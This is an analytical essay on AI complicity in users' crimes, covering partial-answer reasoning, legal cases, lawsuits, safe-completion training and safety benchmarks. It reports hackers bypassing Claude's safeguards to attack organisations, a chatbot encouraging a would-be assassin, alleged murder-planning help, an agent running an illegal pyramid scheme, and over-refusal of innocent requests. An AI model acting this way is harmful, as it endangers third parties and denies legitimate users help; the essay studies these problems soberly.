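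The reply itself also affects who asks, which is harder to allow for. If thieves hear that the service explains how to open locks quietly, more of them will write in, and their share of requests may rise from one per cent last year to three per cent next year. The agency should base each reply on the share of thieves it expects that reply to attract. It should also treat a differently worded message as a different request, because someone who asks how to open a tank without waking the guard is far more likely to be a thief.

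### Can one terrible case decide everything?

Suppose one requester in 100,000 would use the full reply to drain a hospital's generator during an epidemic, causing 10 million of harm. This adds an average of 100 of harm to every full reply, which is ten times what the reply is worth to a legitimate requester and outweighs almost everything else in the calculation. Even the decision to send the partial reply now depends on a guess about how many such thieves the hospital's guards would stop if the thieves had to cut the lock. If the guards would stop 99 in 100, the added harm is 1 per request, and the partial reply is still worth sending at the original one per cent share of misusers. If they would stop only 9 in 10, the added harm is 10 and the agency should refuse.

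The agency should count such cases even though they are very unlikely. If the figures are right, leaving these cases out would risk many lives to save people the price of a lock. But the agency should demand some evidence for the figures, including whether a thief could really reach the generator and whether he would need the agency's advice to open the tank. It should also look for equally rare disasters that refusal might cause, such as a hospital technician losing the key during a power cut.

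If the danger still looks real after these checks, a separate rule for it makes sense. The agency could refuse to explain how to open that model of lock, regardless of what share of requesters are usually thieves, and still answer questions about other models. This will sometimes be too cautious, but in the example a legitimate requester loses 10 on average from a mistaken refusal, while a mistaken answer could cause a loss of 10 million.

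### Does the total settle whether the agency is complicit?

On Kutz's and Girgis's views, the total doesn't determine whether an adviser is complicit. An adviser who sends the full reply because she can't be bothered to write another has no part in the thefts, as far as her intentions go, even though the total is −5,100. If a colleague sends the partial reply hoping that his cousin will use it to rob a pump house, and the cousin does, the colleague is complicit even though the total is +6,920.

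The best response is to accept this. The calculation helps the agency decide which reply to send, but it doesn't determine guilt, so a good total doesn't excuse the colleague. Intention theorists still need a way to choose between replies, however. On their view, neither reply makes a well-meaning adviser complicit, yet one causes fifteen times as much harm as the other.

Lepora and Goodin would instead object that the agency knows its partial reply will probably help some thieves. The 7,920 of value to legitimate requesters may justify sending the reply, but the expected 1,000 of harm still counts against it, so the agency should keep looking for a reply that helps thieves less.

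## Who is complicit when an AI system helps

Suppose the agency uses a language model to run its text-message service. A software company trained the model, the agency wrote its instructions, and nobody at either reads the replies before they go out. A thief asks how to open a locked fuel tank quietly, the model explains, and that night the thief steals the diesel a village needs for its pump. The thief is the principal. The helper could be the model, the company, the agency or some combination of them.

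Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for American lawyers, classifies the companies by what they do with a model. *Creators* train models. *Operators* train them and also run them for the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Integrators*, like the agency, build someone else's model into their own service. Operators and integrators can usually see what people ask and adjust what the model does, so it is easier to accuse them of helping a particular user than to accuse a creator that has only published a model.

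### Can a model share an intention?

Bratman holds that people who share an intention have plans that fit together and respond to each other as they carry them out. A single reply about a lock shows very little of this. If the thief got stuck and never wrote again, the model would do nothing to get him into the tank. The model also fails Girgis's test, since nothing suggests that it wants the thief to keep his plan.

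AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, are harder to classify. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. Chinese hackers bypassed the safeguards of its model Claude and used it against about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude analysed the targets' systems, tested them for weaknesses and extracted data, mostly without human direction. An agent like this does respond to trouble. If one way into a network fails, it tries another. It resembles the agency worker who calculates how much fuel the trucks need to reach the village, since its work succeeds only if the break-in does.

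Whether this amounts to an intention depends on what intentions are. Some agents may have them if they are states that organise behaviour around a goal, but probably no current system does if they require caring about the result. Sheppard, a Californian defence lawyer, takes the stricter view in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (2026), arguing that software cannot want a user to succeed. Sheppard quotes ChatGPT's explanation that it only simulates helping, but this is weak evidence because a model trained to describe itself differently would have given a different answer.

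Even an agent that can have intentions may not share a wrongful intention. If the hackers had persuaded it that the targets had agreed to a security test, it would have intended to enter the targets' networks, but not to do so illegally. Krook notes that the law treats a deceived human helper as an *innocent agent* and holds the deceiver responsible instead.

### The people who set the policy

Theories based on contribution can leave the model's mind aside, because the explanation of the lock helps the thief whether or not anything intended it to. They still need an account of who is responsible for that help. Lepora and Goodin's conditions require someone who contributes knowingly or in culpable ignorance. The company's engineers have never heard of this thief, but they know that some of the people who ask about locks are thieves, and they trained the model to reply as it does. The agency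 knows this too and could have told the model to describe only the noisy method. The engineers and the agency each chose a *policy*, meaning whatever determines the reply to every message of that kind.

If the model is not an agent, a company whose model gives instructions to a thief has helped the thief in much the same way as if it had printed them in a manual, because no other agent chose to give the reply. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Just Security describes, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

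The comparison with a manual is imperfect because a publisher knows what its manual says, while a model may answer the same question differently on different days and can do things its creators did not expect. According to Just Security, this unpredictability arguably protects creators, since most crimes require knowledge or intent. But a company can often predict how frequently its model will give a certain kind of answer, even if it cannot predict a single reply. If it tests the model on a thousand questions about locks and 300 replies describe the quiet method, it knows roughly how often the model will describe that method after release.

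### Should the model count as a helper too?

When the thief's message arrives, only the model can decide how much to tell him. A rule such as "give the least help that serves the good purpose" is useless at that moment unless the model can apply it. If the model can distinguish an owner who has lost a key from someone who wants to avoid waking the guard, it makes sense to assess its replies by the standards used for a human adviser.

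Another argument is that blaming only people leaves no one to answer for some harms. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make him lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend it, the developer did not foresee it, and the people the agent hired online may not have understood what they were joining. Sheppard suggests prosecuting "the functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot's replies assist a foreseeable crime of which it has full knowledge, though she leaves open whom to punish.

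That is a serious omission, because complicity makes a helper answerable, and it is hard to see how a model could answer for anything. Krook points out that if a court punished one instance of a model, the user could open a new chat. If it punished the whole model, it would shut down many instances that had done nothing wrong. Blaming the model might also help the company avoid blame, as Air Canada tried to do.

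What the model should say and who is to blame are better treated as separate questions. One can treat the model as a helper when answering the first, since calling something a helper implies no blame, and hold people responsible for the policy that produced the reply. This works less well for the pyramid scheme, because nobody chose a policy of setting one up. The people who released the agent may still be to blame for carelessness, which is a different fault from complicity.

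### Accessories in English and American law

In an English case, Jaswant Singh Chail created an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika and, in December 2021, told it that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. According to Krook, the chatbot replied that it was impressed and that his plan was "very wise", and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow at Windsor Castle (Krook says Buckingham Palace). Krook reports that the judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the AI itself was culpable or focus on Replika's liability.

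Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English law requires an accessory to encourage or assist the crime, and to intend to do so while knowing the facts that make it criminal. Very little encouragement is enough. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the court thought it would be sufficient for a man who hears that someone plans to kill his wife to answer "oh goody". Sarai said much more than that, but the law does not recognise it as having a mind that could form the required intent.

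Krook works through five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and people the agent hires. Of these twenty positions, he counts one with clear liability (a user who deliberately employs an agent to commit a crime), ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with none. This tally makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the AI agent, which the law never holds liable, but a guilty user can still be punished for the crime. The real gaps are cases in which nobody is liable, such as the pyramid scheme, or a crime by an agent whose user nobody can identify.

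Krook also relies on a rule that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Citing a Privy Council decision of 1985, he says that a user whose agent commits a larger crime than the user intended may be liable if the user foresaw it as possible. The court held in *Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intention, so the user is harder to convict than Krook suggests.

Developers are even safer in the United States, because federal law usually requires an accomplice to act with the purpose of making the crime succeed. Just Security illustrates this with two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited advertisements to hide that they were for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation. Two company officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies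 after repeated official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial.

The guide identifies three differences that bear on a helper's purpose: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around the crime. A general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx on the last two, but it may look more like Backpage on the first because it can tailor its advice to one person's plan. No court ruled that FedEx's conduct was lawful, so the FedEx case is better evidence of what prosecutors find hard to prove than of what the law permits.

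Just Security also cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a platform does not aid terrorism merely by providing generic services that terrorists misuse. To be liable, it must take part in the wrong in a "conscious, voluntary, and culpable" way. That was a civil case under an anti-terrorism statute, but it suggests the same conclusion.

Sheppard reaches a similar conclusion under Californian law. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but he gave them no special treatment and charged them no more than others. The court held that he was not a party to their offences. Sheppard thinks developers could defend themselves in the same way. That defence might not extend to serious crimes, because *Lauria* concerned a minor offence and the court left open whether knowledge alone could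 be enough to infer intent in serious cases.

A developer could also commit a crime of its own by consciously ignoring a danger. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a woman kept walking two large dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building after many warnings and about thirty incidents, until they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that the killing could be murder if she was aware that she was endangering life. Just Security argues that a developer might face charges if it refused to adopt feasible safeguards after repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model to cause specific and imminent harm. Prosecutors would not have to show that the developer wanted any user's crime to succeed, because the charge would rest on its own response to the risk.

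### What the lawsuits allege

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than fifty lawsuits over harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Many concern suicide, but those most relevant to complicity involve users who attacked other people. These lawsuits allege quite different kinds of help.

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are mostly about information. Sheppard writes that on the day of the attack the gunman asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at his university, when the student union was busiest, and how to use his gun. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and sued the company in June 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*).

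OpenAI says it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow replies that the First Amendment can't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

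The argument about factual information has some force under a contribution theory, since opening hours that anyone can look up add little to an attack. It has less force if the questions, taken together, showed what the gunman intended. The parties dispute whether they did.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina suit alleging more tailored help, in which ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it. If a court finds that this happened, the help would be much closer to the detailed assistance that counted against Backpage's staff. It would be as hard as before to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the murder.

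The lawsuits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are largely about OpenAI not warning the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The plaintiffs in one suit allege that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account for planning gun violence, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI says that the messages did not show the imminent and credible risk it then required before telling the police, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

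Seven families sued OpenAI in April, alleging that it failed to notify the police and aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September. NPR reports that they also allege that public-relations officials overruled a safety team that wanted to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has sued too, and its attorney general compared the company to a person who "aids, encourages or conspires", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. But the province's legal claim is that OpenAI was negligent and its product unsafe, which the province could prove without showing complicity.

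OpenAI's alleged silence and ChatGPT's alleged help need to be judged separately. On the silence, Donohue would ask whether OpenAI had a duty to speak, and Gardner would ask whether it was well placed to prevent the shooting. A company whose staff had read the messages has a harder time denying that it was well placed than one that had seen nothing. Neither question depends on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. Closing the account may have ended one source of help, but it did not warn the people in danger.

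Courts had decided very little about these claims by early December 2026. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep most of the shooter's chats secret but allowed redactions for matters such as "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her order did not settle whether OpenAI is liable. The parties also disagree about whether the cases should be heard in California or British Columbia.

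An earlier ruling, from May 2025, went further. A federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies, whose chatbot had exchanged messages with her 14-year-old son moments before he killed himself. Rinkerman notes that the judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's alleged wrongdoing. In that claim, the chatbot company is the principal and Google, as a supplier of its technology, is the helper. The judge decided only that the claims were adequately stated, not that they were true.

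### How people divide the blame

Juries will bring their own ideas about who causes what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five online experiments in which British and American participants read a fictional story about a human and an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the human and the AI each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each.

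| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

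In the first row, the misuse case, participants blamed the user far more than the AI, even though the AI did the hacking. Earlier research on pairs of humans had found that people usually see the one who carries out an order as the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to disobey. The fourth row supports this, because a human who followed the same order from an AI received 87 points of blame, 40 more than the AI in the first row.

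Another experiment added the developer. In its misuse story, the developer had found during testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but rated the two about equally as causes and thought the developer better able to foresee the harm. In a second story, the user asked only for money and the developer had skipped the safety tests. The developer's ratings were much the same in both stories. Adding a developer lowered the user's ratings, especially in the second story, and hardly changed the AI's.

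Neither story included a developer that had tested its system carefully and fixed the problems it found, so the experiment doesn't show that people blame developers simply for being developers. The AI in these stories also commits the crime itself, whereas when a chatbot explains how a lock works, someone else commits the theft. One would expect the chatbot to receive less blame than 47, but participants didn't judge that case.

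The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the split reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's blame did not change significantly (87 with a single AI and 93 with a divided one). A company that describes its product to a jury as separate parts might therefore shift some blame away from a careless user, but probably not from one who ordered the crime.

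### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for their models that take positions on how much a model may help. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect. Claude should also consider how much its answer adds to what is freely available, whether it would be a direct or a distant cause, and whether the people at risk have consented. Most of these factors are close to Lepora and Goodin's measures of badness and contribution.

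The constitution is stricter about harm Claude does directly than about harm that happens through someone else's free choice. Gardner would recognise this distinction. Kaiserman would object that another person's choice makes no difference in itself, though he could accept the distinction as a rough guide, since help that works through another person is often further from being sufficient for the harm.

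Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so the constitution advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response for the whole group. The agency made the same calculation about its thousand requesters. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

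Anthropic also forbids Claude to give a worse answer while pretending that it is the best it can do. Claude may decline part of a task, and need not always explain why, but it should not hide that it is declining. For the fuel tank, it could describe how to cut the lock and say that it won't explain quieter methods. The drawback is that a thief would learn that quieter methods exist. But a secretly weakened answer would mislead the 990 honest people into thinking they had to destroy their locks, and they would not know to seek help elsewhere. The doctor who leaves a prisoner's fears out of a medical certificate is in a different position, because she knows its readers are torturers.

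OpenAI's Model Spec likewise says that when a model can't safely do everything a user asks, it should still help with what it can. It also says models should not assume bad intentions without evidence, but should refuse when a user reveals a wrongful purpose, even if they would normally give the same help. A model may therefore tell someone where to buy a knife, but not if he has just said he wants to stab his brother. On a contribution theory, the statement matters because it makes harm much more likely. On an intention theory, a shop assistant who sells him the knife is still not complicit unless the assistant wants the stabbing, so the Model Spec's rule is stricter than that theory requires.

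These documents guide the model and say little about who is to blame when it answers badly. They could still matter in court. A company with written rules against helping criminals has some evidence that it did not intend to help them. But if the company releases a model after its own tests show that the model often breaks those rules, the same document shows that the company understood the danger.

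### Vetting the people who ask

A developer can also reduce its uncertainty by finding out who is asking. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. According to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber features to a small group of testers.

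Security researchers need to attack systems to find their weaknesses, so the same answer can serve a defender or a criminal. Vetting divides requesters into groups with different proportions of misusers. In the fuel tank example, the full reply was best only if there were more than 700 legitimate requesters for every misuser. The general public may never meet that standard, but people who have proved they own a tank might. The agency could then explain the quiet method to them and give everyone else the partial reply.

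Giving vetted people more help works only as well as the checks. A criminal may steal a vetted person's password or get a job at a vetted firm, and then get better help than the public version would give him. Some legitimate requesters will fail the checks because they work alone or lack the right documents. Vetting also can't separate a requester's good aims from his bad ones. A government may want the same tool to protect its hospitals and to break into a neighbour's, much as the militia wants diesel for a pump and for raids.

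A company that serves anonymous strangers can often plead that it did not know what any of them wanted. That plea is harder to make once the company has asked a customer about his work and approved him, particularly if it then ignores signs that he lied. A developer that avoids vetting customers for this reason is protecting itself from blame at the expense of the people those customers might attack.

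## Partial answers from AI systems: training and test results

Most chatbot users are unvetted, so the model must decide how much to help from their messages alone. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to choose between complying and refusing. In August 2025, it described a way of training them to give *safe completions*, answers that help as far as a safety limit allows.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. An older OpenAI model, o3, fully answered one wording of the question but refused another that asked for the same information and sounded slightly more sinister. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained by the new method, withheld the figures even for the innocent wording. Instead, it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a template for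 the calculation with the numbers left blank.

### How the training works

OpenAI sorts safety-related prompts into categories, such as privacy and illicit wrongdoing, and specifies what a safe answer in each category may contain. For wrongdoing, the test is whether an answer provides *meaningful facilitation*, which means making a harmful act materially easier. A model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not detailed instructions.

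In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the specification, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The model in training learns from the rest, but it is given only the prompt, so it has to learn to apply the specification from memory. It learns three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer to a restricted one, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to answer.

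In the second stage, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another scores helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful *directly*, by doing what the user asked, or *indirectly*, by offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. The two scores are then multiplied:

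reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose the aid agency's text-message service receives this question: "Diesel keeps disappearing from the tank at our pump house. How do thieves usually get into tanks like ours?" Most people who send it look after a tank, but a thief could send it too. With invented scores, the possible replies might compare as follows:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
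| Full account of how thieves open and drain a tank | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Overview of a tank's weak points | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Advice on protecting the tank and checking its level every evening | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Refusal that suggests asking the tank's supplier | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The full account is as helpful as the advice on protection, but its low safety score leaves it with less reward than a polite refusal. The bare refusal is perfectly safe but gets almost no reward. Under refusal training, the model would have had to treat the question as either innocent or malicious, though the wording doesn't show which it is, and then give something like the full account or the bare refusal.

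The graders score the answer, so the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants. An exception, also in OpenAI's Model Spec, applies when the user states a harmful aim. If a man adds that he plans to rob a tank, the model should not give him even an overview.

### GPT-5 against o3

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. One pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in much more than their safety training. The other was two experimental models meant to differ only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training.

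A grading model classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three types, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and made little difference on the others. The model trained this way did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

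GPT-5's failures also tended to be less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts about potentially dangerous biology, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. One would expect this from a reward that is lower for more severe violations.

Safe-completion training also made the experimental model more helpful, most of all on malicious prompts, where its helpfulness score rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. The graders scored helpfulness only for safe answers, and gave a hard refusal 1 point, safety education 2 and suitable alternatives 3. Much of the gain therefore came from declining requests in more informative ways. Because unsafe answers were left out, each model's average covers a different set of answers, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

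### How people rated the answers

All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests, which used its policies to define what counted as safe. As a check, OpenAI recruited outside reviewers and did not show them the policies. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared a pair of answers without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
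|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Experimental model with safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Experimental model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. When reviewers had to choose which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm, they also tended to prefer the models with safe-completion training.

This is some evidence that people like partial answers, but the reviewers were judging replies to somebody else's question. They could say whether advice about a diesel tank looked useful, but they wouldn't find out, as the tank's keeper would, whether the thefts stopped. They also saw two answers side by side, while a user normally sees one and may not realise what is missing from it. They compared partial answers with those of models that had learned to comply or refuse. Their preferences don't show how much an honest requester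 would mind getting a partial answer when a full one was possible.

### One task with three aims

Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *OpenSafeIntent*, a test published in July 2026, cites Oyster-I, a proposal for models that guide users towards safer alternatives, and Health-ORSC-Bench, which tests partial answers to health questions.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in OpenAI's comparison and many others. If the benign, dual-use and malicious prompts are about different things, a model may treat them differently because some are more technical or easier. OpenSafeIntent therefore has three versions of each task. In the diesel example, one person would say he wants to secure his own tank, another would give no reason for asking how thieves get in, and a third would say he wants to steal fuel.

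The test contains 115 such sets. Each also includes four rewordings of the dual-use version, which makes 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 generated the prompts, partly from an existing collection of unsafe requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets. They agreed that the three versions of each task were about the same thing, and judged nearly all of the dual-use versions to be ambiguous.

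For each answer, an automatic grader decides whether it is safe and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The answer's *utility* is its helpfulness if it is safe, and zero if it is not. Uppaal and colleagues then calculate four main measures:

- *Mean Safety* is the proportion of all answers that are safe.
- *Triplet Safety* is the proportion of tasks on which all three answers are safe.
- *Mean Utility* is the average utility across the three versions.
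- *Worst-Case Utility* takes the less useful of the benign and dual-use answers to each task, and averages these.

They tested twenty models, including the following:

| Model | Utility on dual-use requests | Worst-Case Utility | Mean Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
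| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Average of all twenty | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

Even an ideal model would have a Mean Utility below 1, because it often can't safely do much for someone with a malicious aim. The dual-use scores are more informative, and they could be much higher.

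Small differences between models don't mean much, because GPT-5.4, which came first, also wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every model, including itself. The grader also seems to have been lenient. When the students scored a sample of another model's answers, they rated the dual-use ones more harmful than the grader had, by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 3.

### What an average hides

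Two hypothetical models each answer three tasks in all three versions, and each gives three unsafe answers out of nine. The first gives all three on a single task, while the second gives one on every task. Both have a Mean Safety of 67 per cent, but Triplet Safety is 67 per cent for the first and zero for the second.

Uppaal and colleagues found differences of this kind. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had similar Mean Safety, so they would seem about equally reliable from their averages alone, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

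However, Triplet Safety doesn't measure how well a model adjusts its help to the user's aim. The first imaginary model scores well because its failures are all on one task, where it is unsafe even for the user with a harmless aim. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on Triplet Safety but zero on utility, so the measure is informative only alongside utility.

On tasks where a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, the dual-use answer had only 0.04 less utility on average than the benign one. So a safe answer to an ambiguous request can keep nearly all of the benefit, although these may have been the tasks where such an answer was easiest to write.

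Small changes in wording often mattered too. Models answered all five equivalent wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53 per cent of cases and unsafely in 21 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent or so, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. The usefulness of the safe answers also varied with wording, considerably for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and much less for GPT-5.4.

Models were also more consistently safe when users asked for a plan or procedure than when they asked for an explanation or help fixing a fault. This suggests that models are better at recognising dangerous instructions than dangerous explanations.

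### Vague answers can be unsafe

A common way to make an answer safer is to make it less specific. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by sorting the answers to dual-use requests into kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe answers of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

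Models hardly ever refused outright, and general discussion was unsafe at least as often as a direct answer. A general answer can reveal weak points without giving any instructions. For instance, telling someone that tanks are easiest to rob while the guards are changing shifts includes no technical detail but would be quite useful to a thief. Advice on protecting the tank gives the keeper something specific to do and is much less useful to the thief.

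The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Models may give vague answers mostly to requests that are hard to answer safely, which would make vagueness look more dangerous than it is. Part of the disagreement with OpenAI may also be about definitions, because OpenAI's policy generally treats high-level information as safe and the grader evidently often did not. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that removing the procedure from an answer makes it safe.

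Uppaal and colleagues also asked why models give unsafe answers. They took the dual-use requests that each model had answered unsafely, showed them to the model again without its answers, and asked how one should respond. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they concluded that it had failed to detect the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they concluded that it had recognised the risk but not acted on it. Both failures were common, and GPT-5.4 was more prone to the second. A developer would probably need a different remedy for each, since more training in spotting risks would do little for a model that already recognises them.

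### Real questions about computer security

The OpenSafeIntent prompts are artificial, whereas *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used real questions from a public computer security forum. Three experts chose 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions, and kept a question only if all three agreed on it. The eight models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

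When asked directly, the models nearly always gave full help with the benign questions. On the ambiguous ones, they gave full help in 301 of 400 cases, gave partial help in 76 and refused in 9. In the other 14, the provider's system blocked the request before the model could answer. OpenAI's three models gave 47 of the 76 partial answers. This is consistent with safe-completion training working, but other differences between the companies' models could also explain it.

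The experts called a question ambiguous when its purpose or the user's authorisation was unclear, so that partial help or a refusal would be reasonable. Some of these users surely had good reasons for asking, so not all of the 301 full answers were mistakes. The study measured how much help the models gave but didn't assess how often that was the right amount.

Earlier turns in the conversation also affected how much the models helped. Yang and colleagues gave the models fabricated conversations that ended with the same ambiguous questions. The models gave full help in 58 per cent of cases after an earlier refusal and in 81 per cent after earlier cooperation, although the user's purpose was equally unclear in both. In a separate experiment, a longer discussion of the task reduced full help from 74 to 57 per cent, and the models also stopped giving full help with some benign questions.

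An adviser should consider earlier messages that reveal what the user wants, but the adviser's own earlier refusal or agreement reveals very little about that. People can also combine individually harmless answers into something harmful, which no test of single answers can detect.

### What a model has learned about its users

A model may learn expectations about its users in training. In October 2026, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson investigated this in *Social Priors* by further training copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on artificial articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The texts described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another, they mostly used it to exploit others. In a third, they pursued legitimate goals of their own, and in a fourth, they were simply getting a task done.

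The training changed how willing the models were to cooperate. In one game, a model has 10 dollars and can send some of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. After seeing that the other player had returned little in ten earlier exchanges, the model trained on helpful users still sent 4.30 dollars, while the one trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents. The second model sent more than 7 dollars to a random device with the same poor record, so general caution about money does not explain the 8 cents.

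In a simulation of a shared fishery, five ordinary copies of the model kept the lake stocked for a full year. When Kumar and colleagues replaced one with the copy trained on exploitative users, none of the 15 groups kept the lake stocked that long.

They also used the OpenSafeIntent requests. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of the benign requests, while none of the others did so for more than 2 per cent. It chose to give slightly less help than the original model with benign requests but much more with malicious ones, for which it scored 0.27 for assistance, compared with the original's 0.03. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, a human adviser who behaved like this would be in a bad position, because she would be helping her clients while believing she knew what they were planning.

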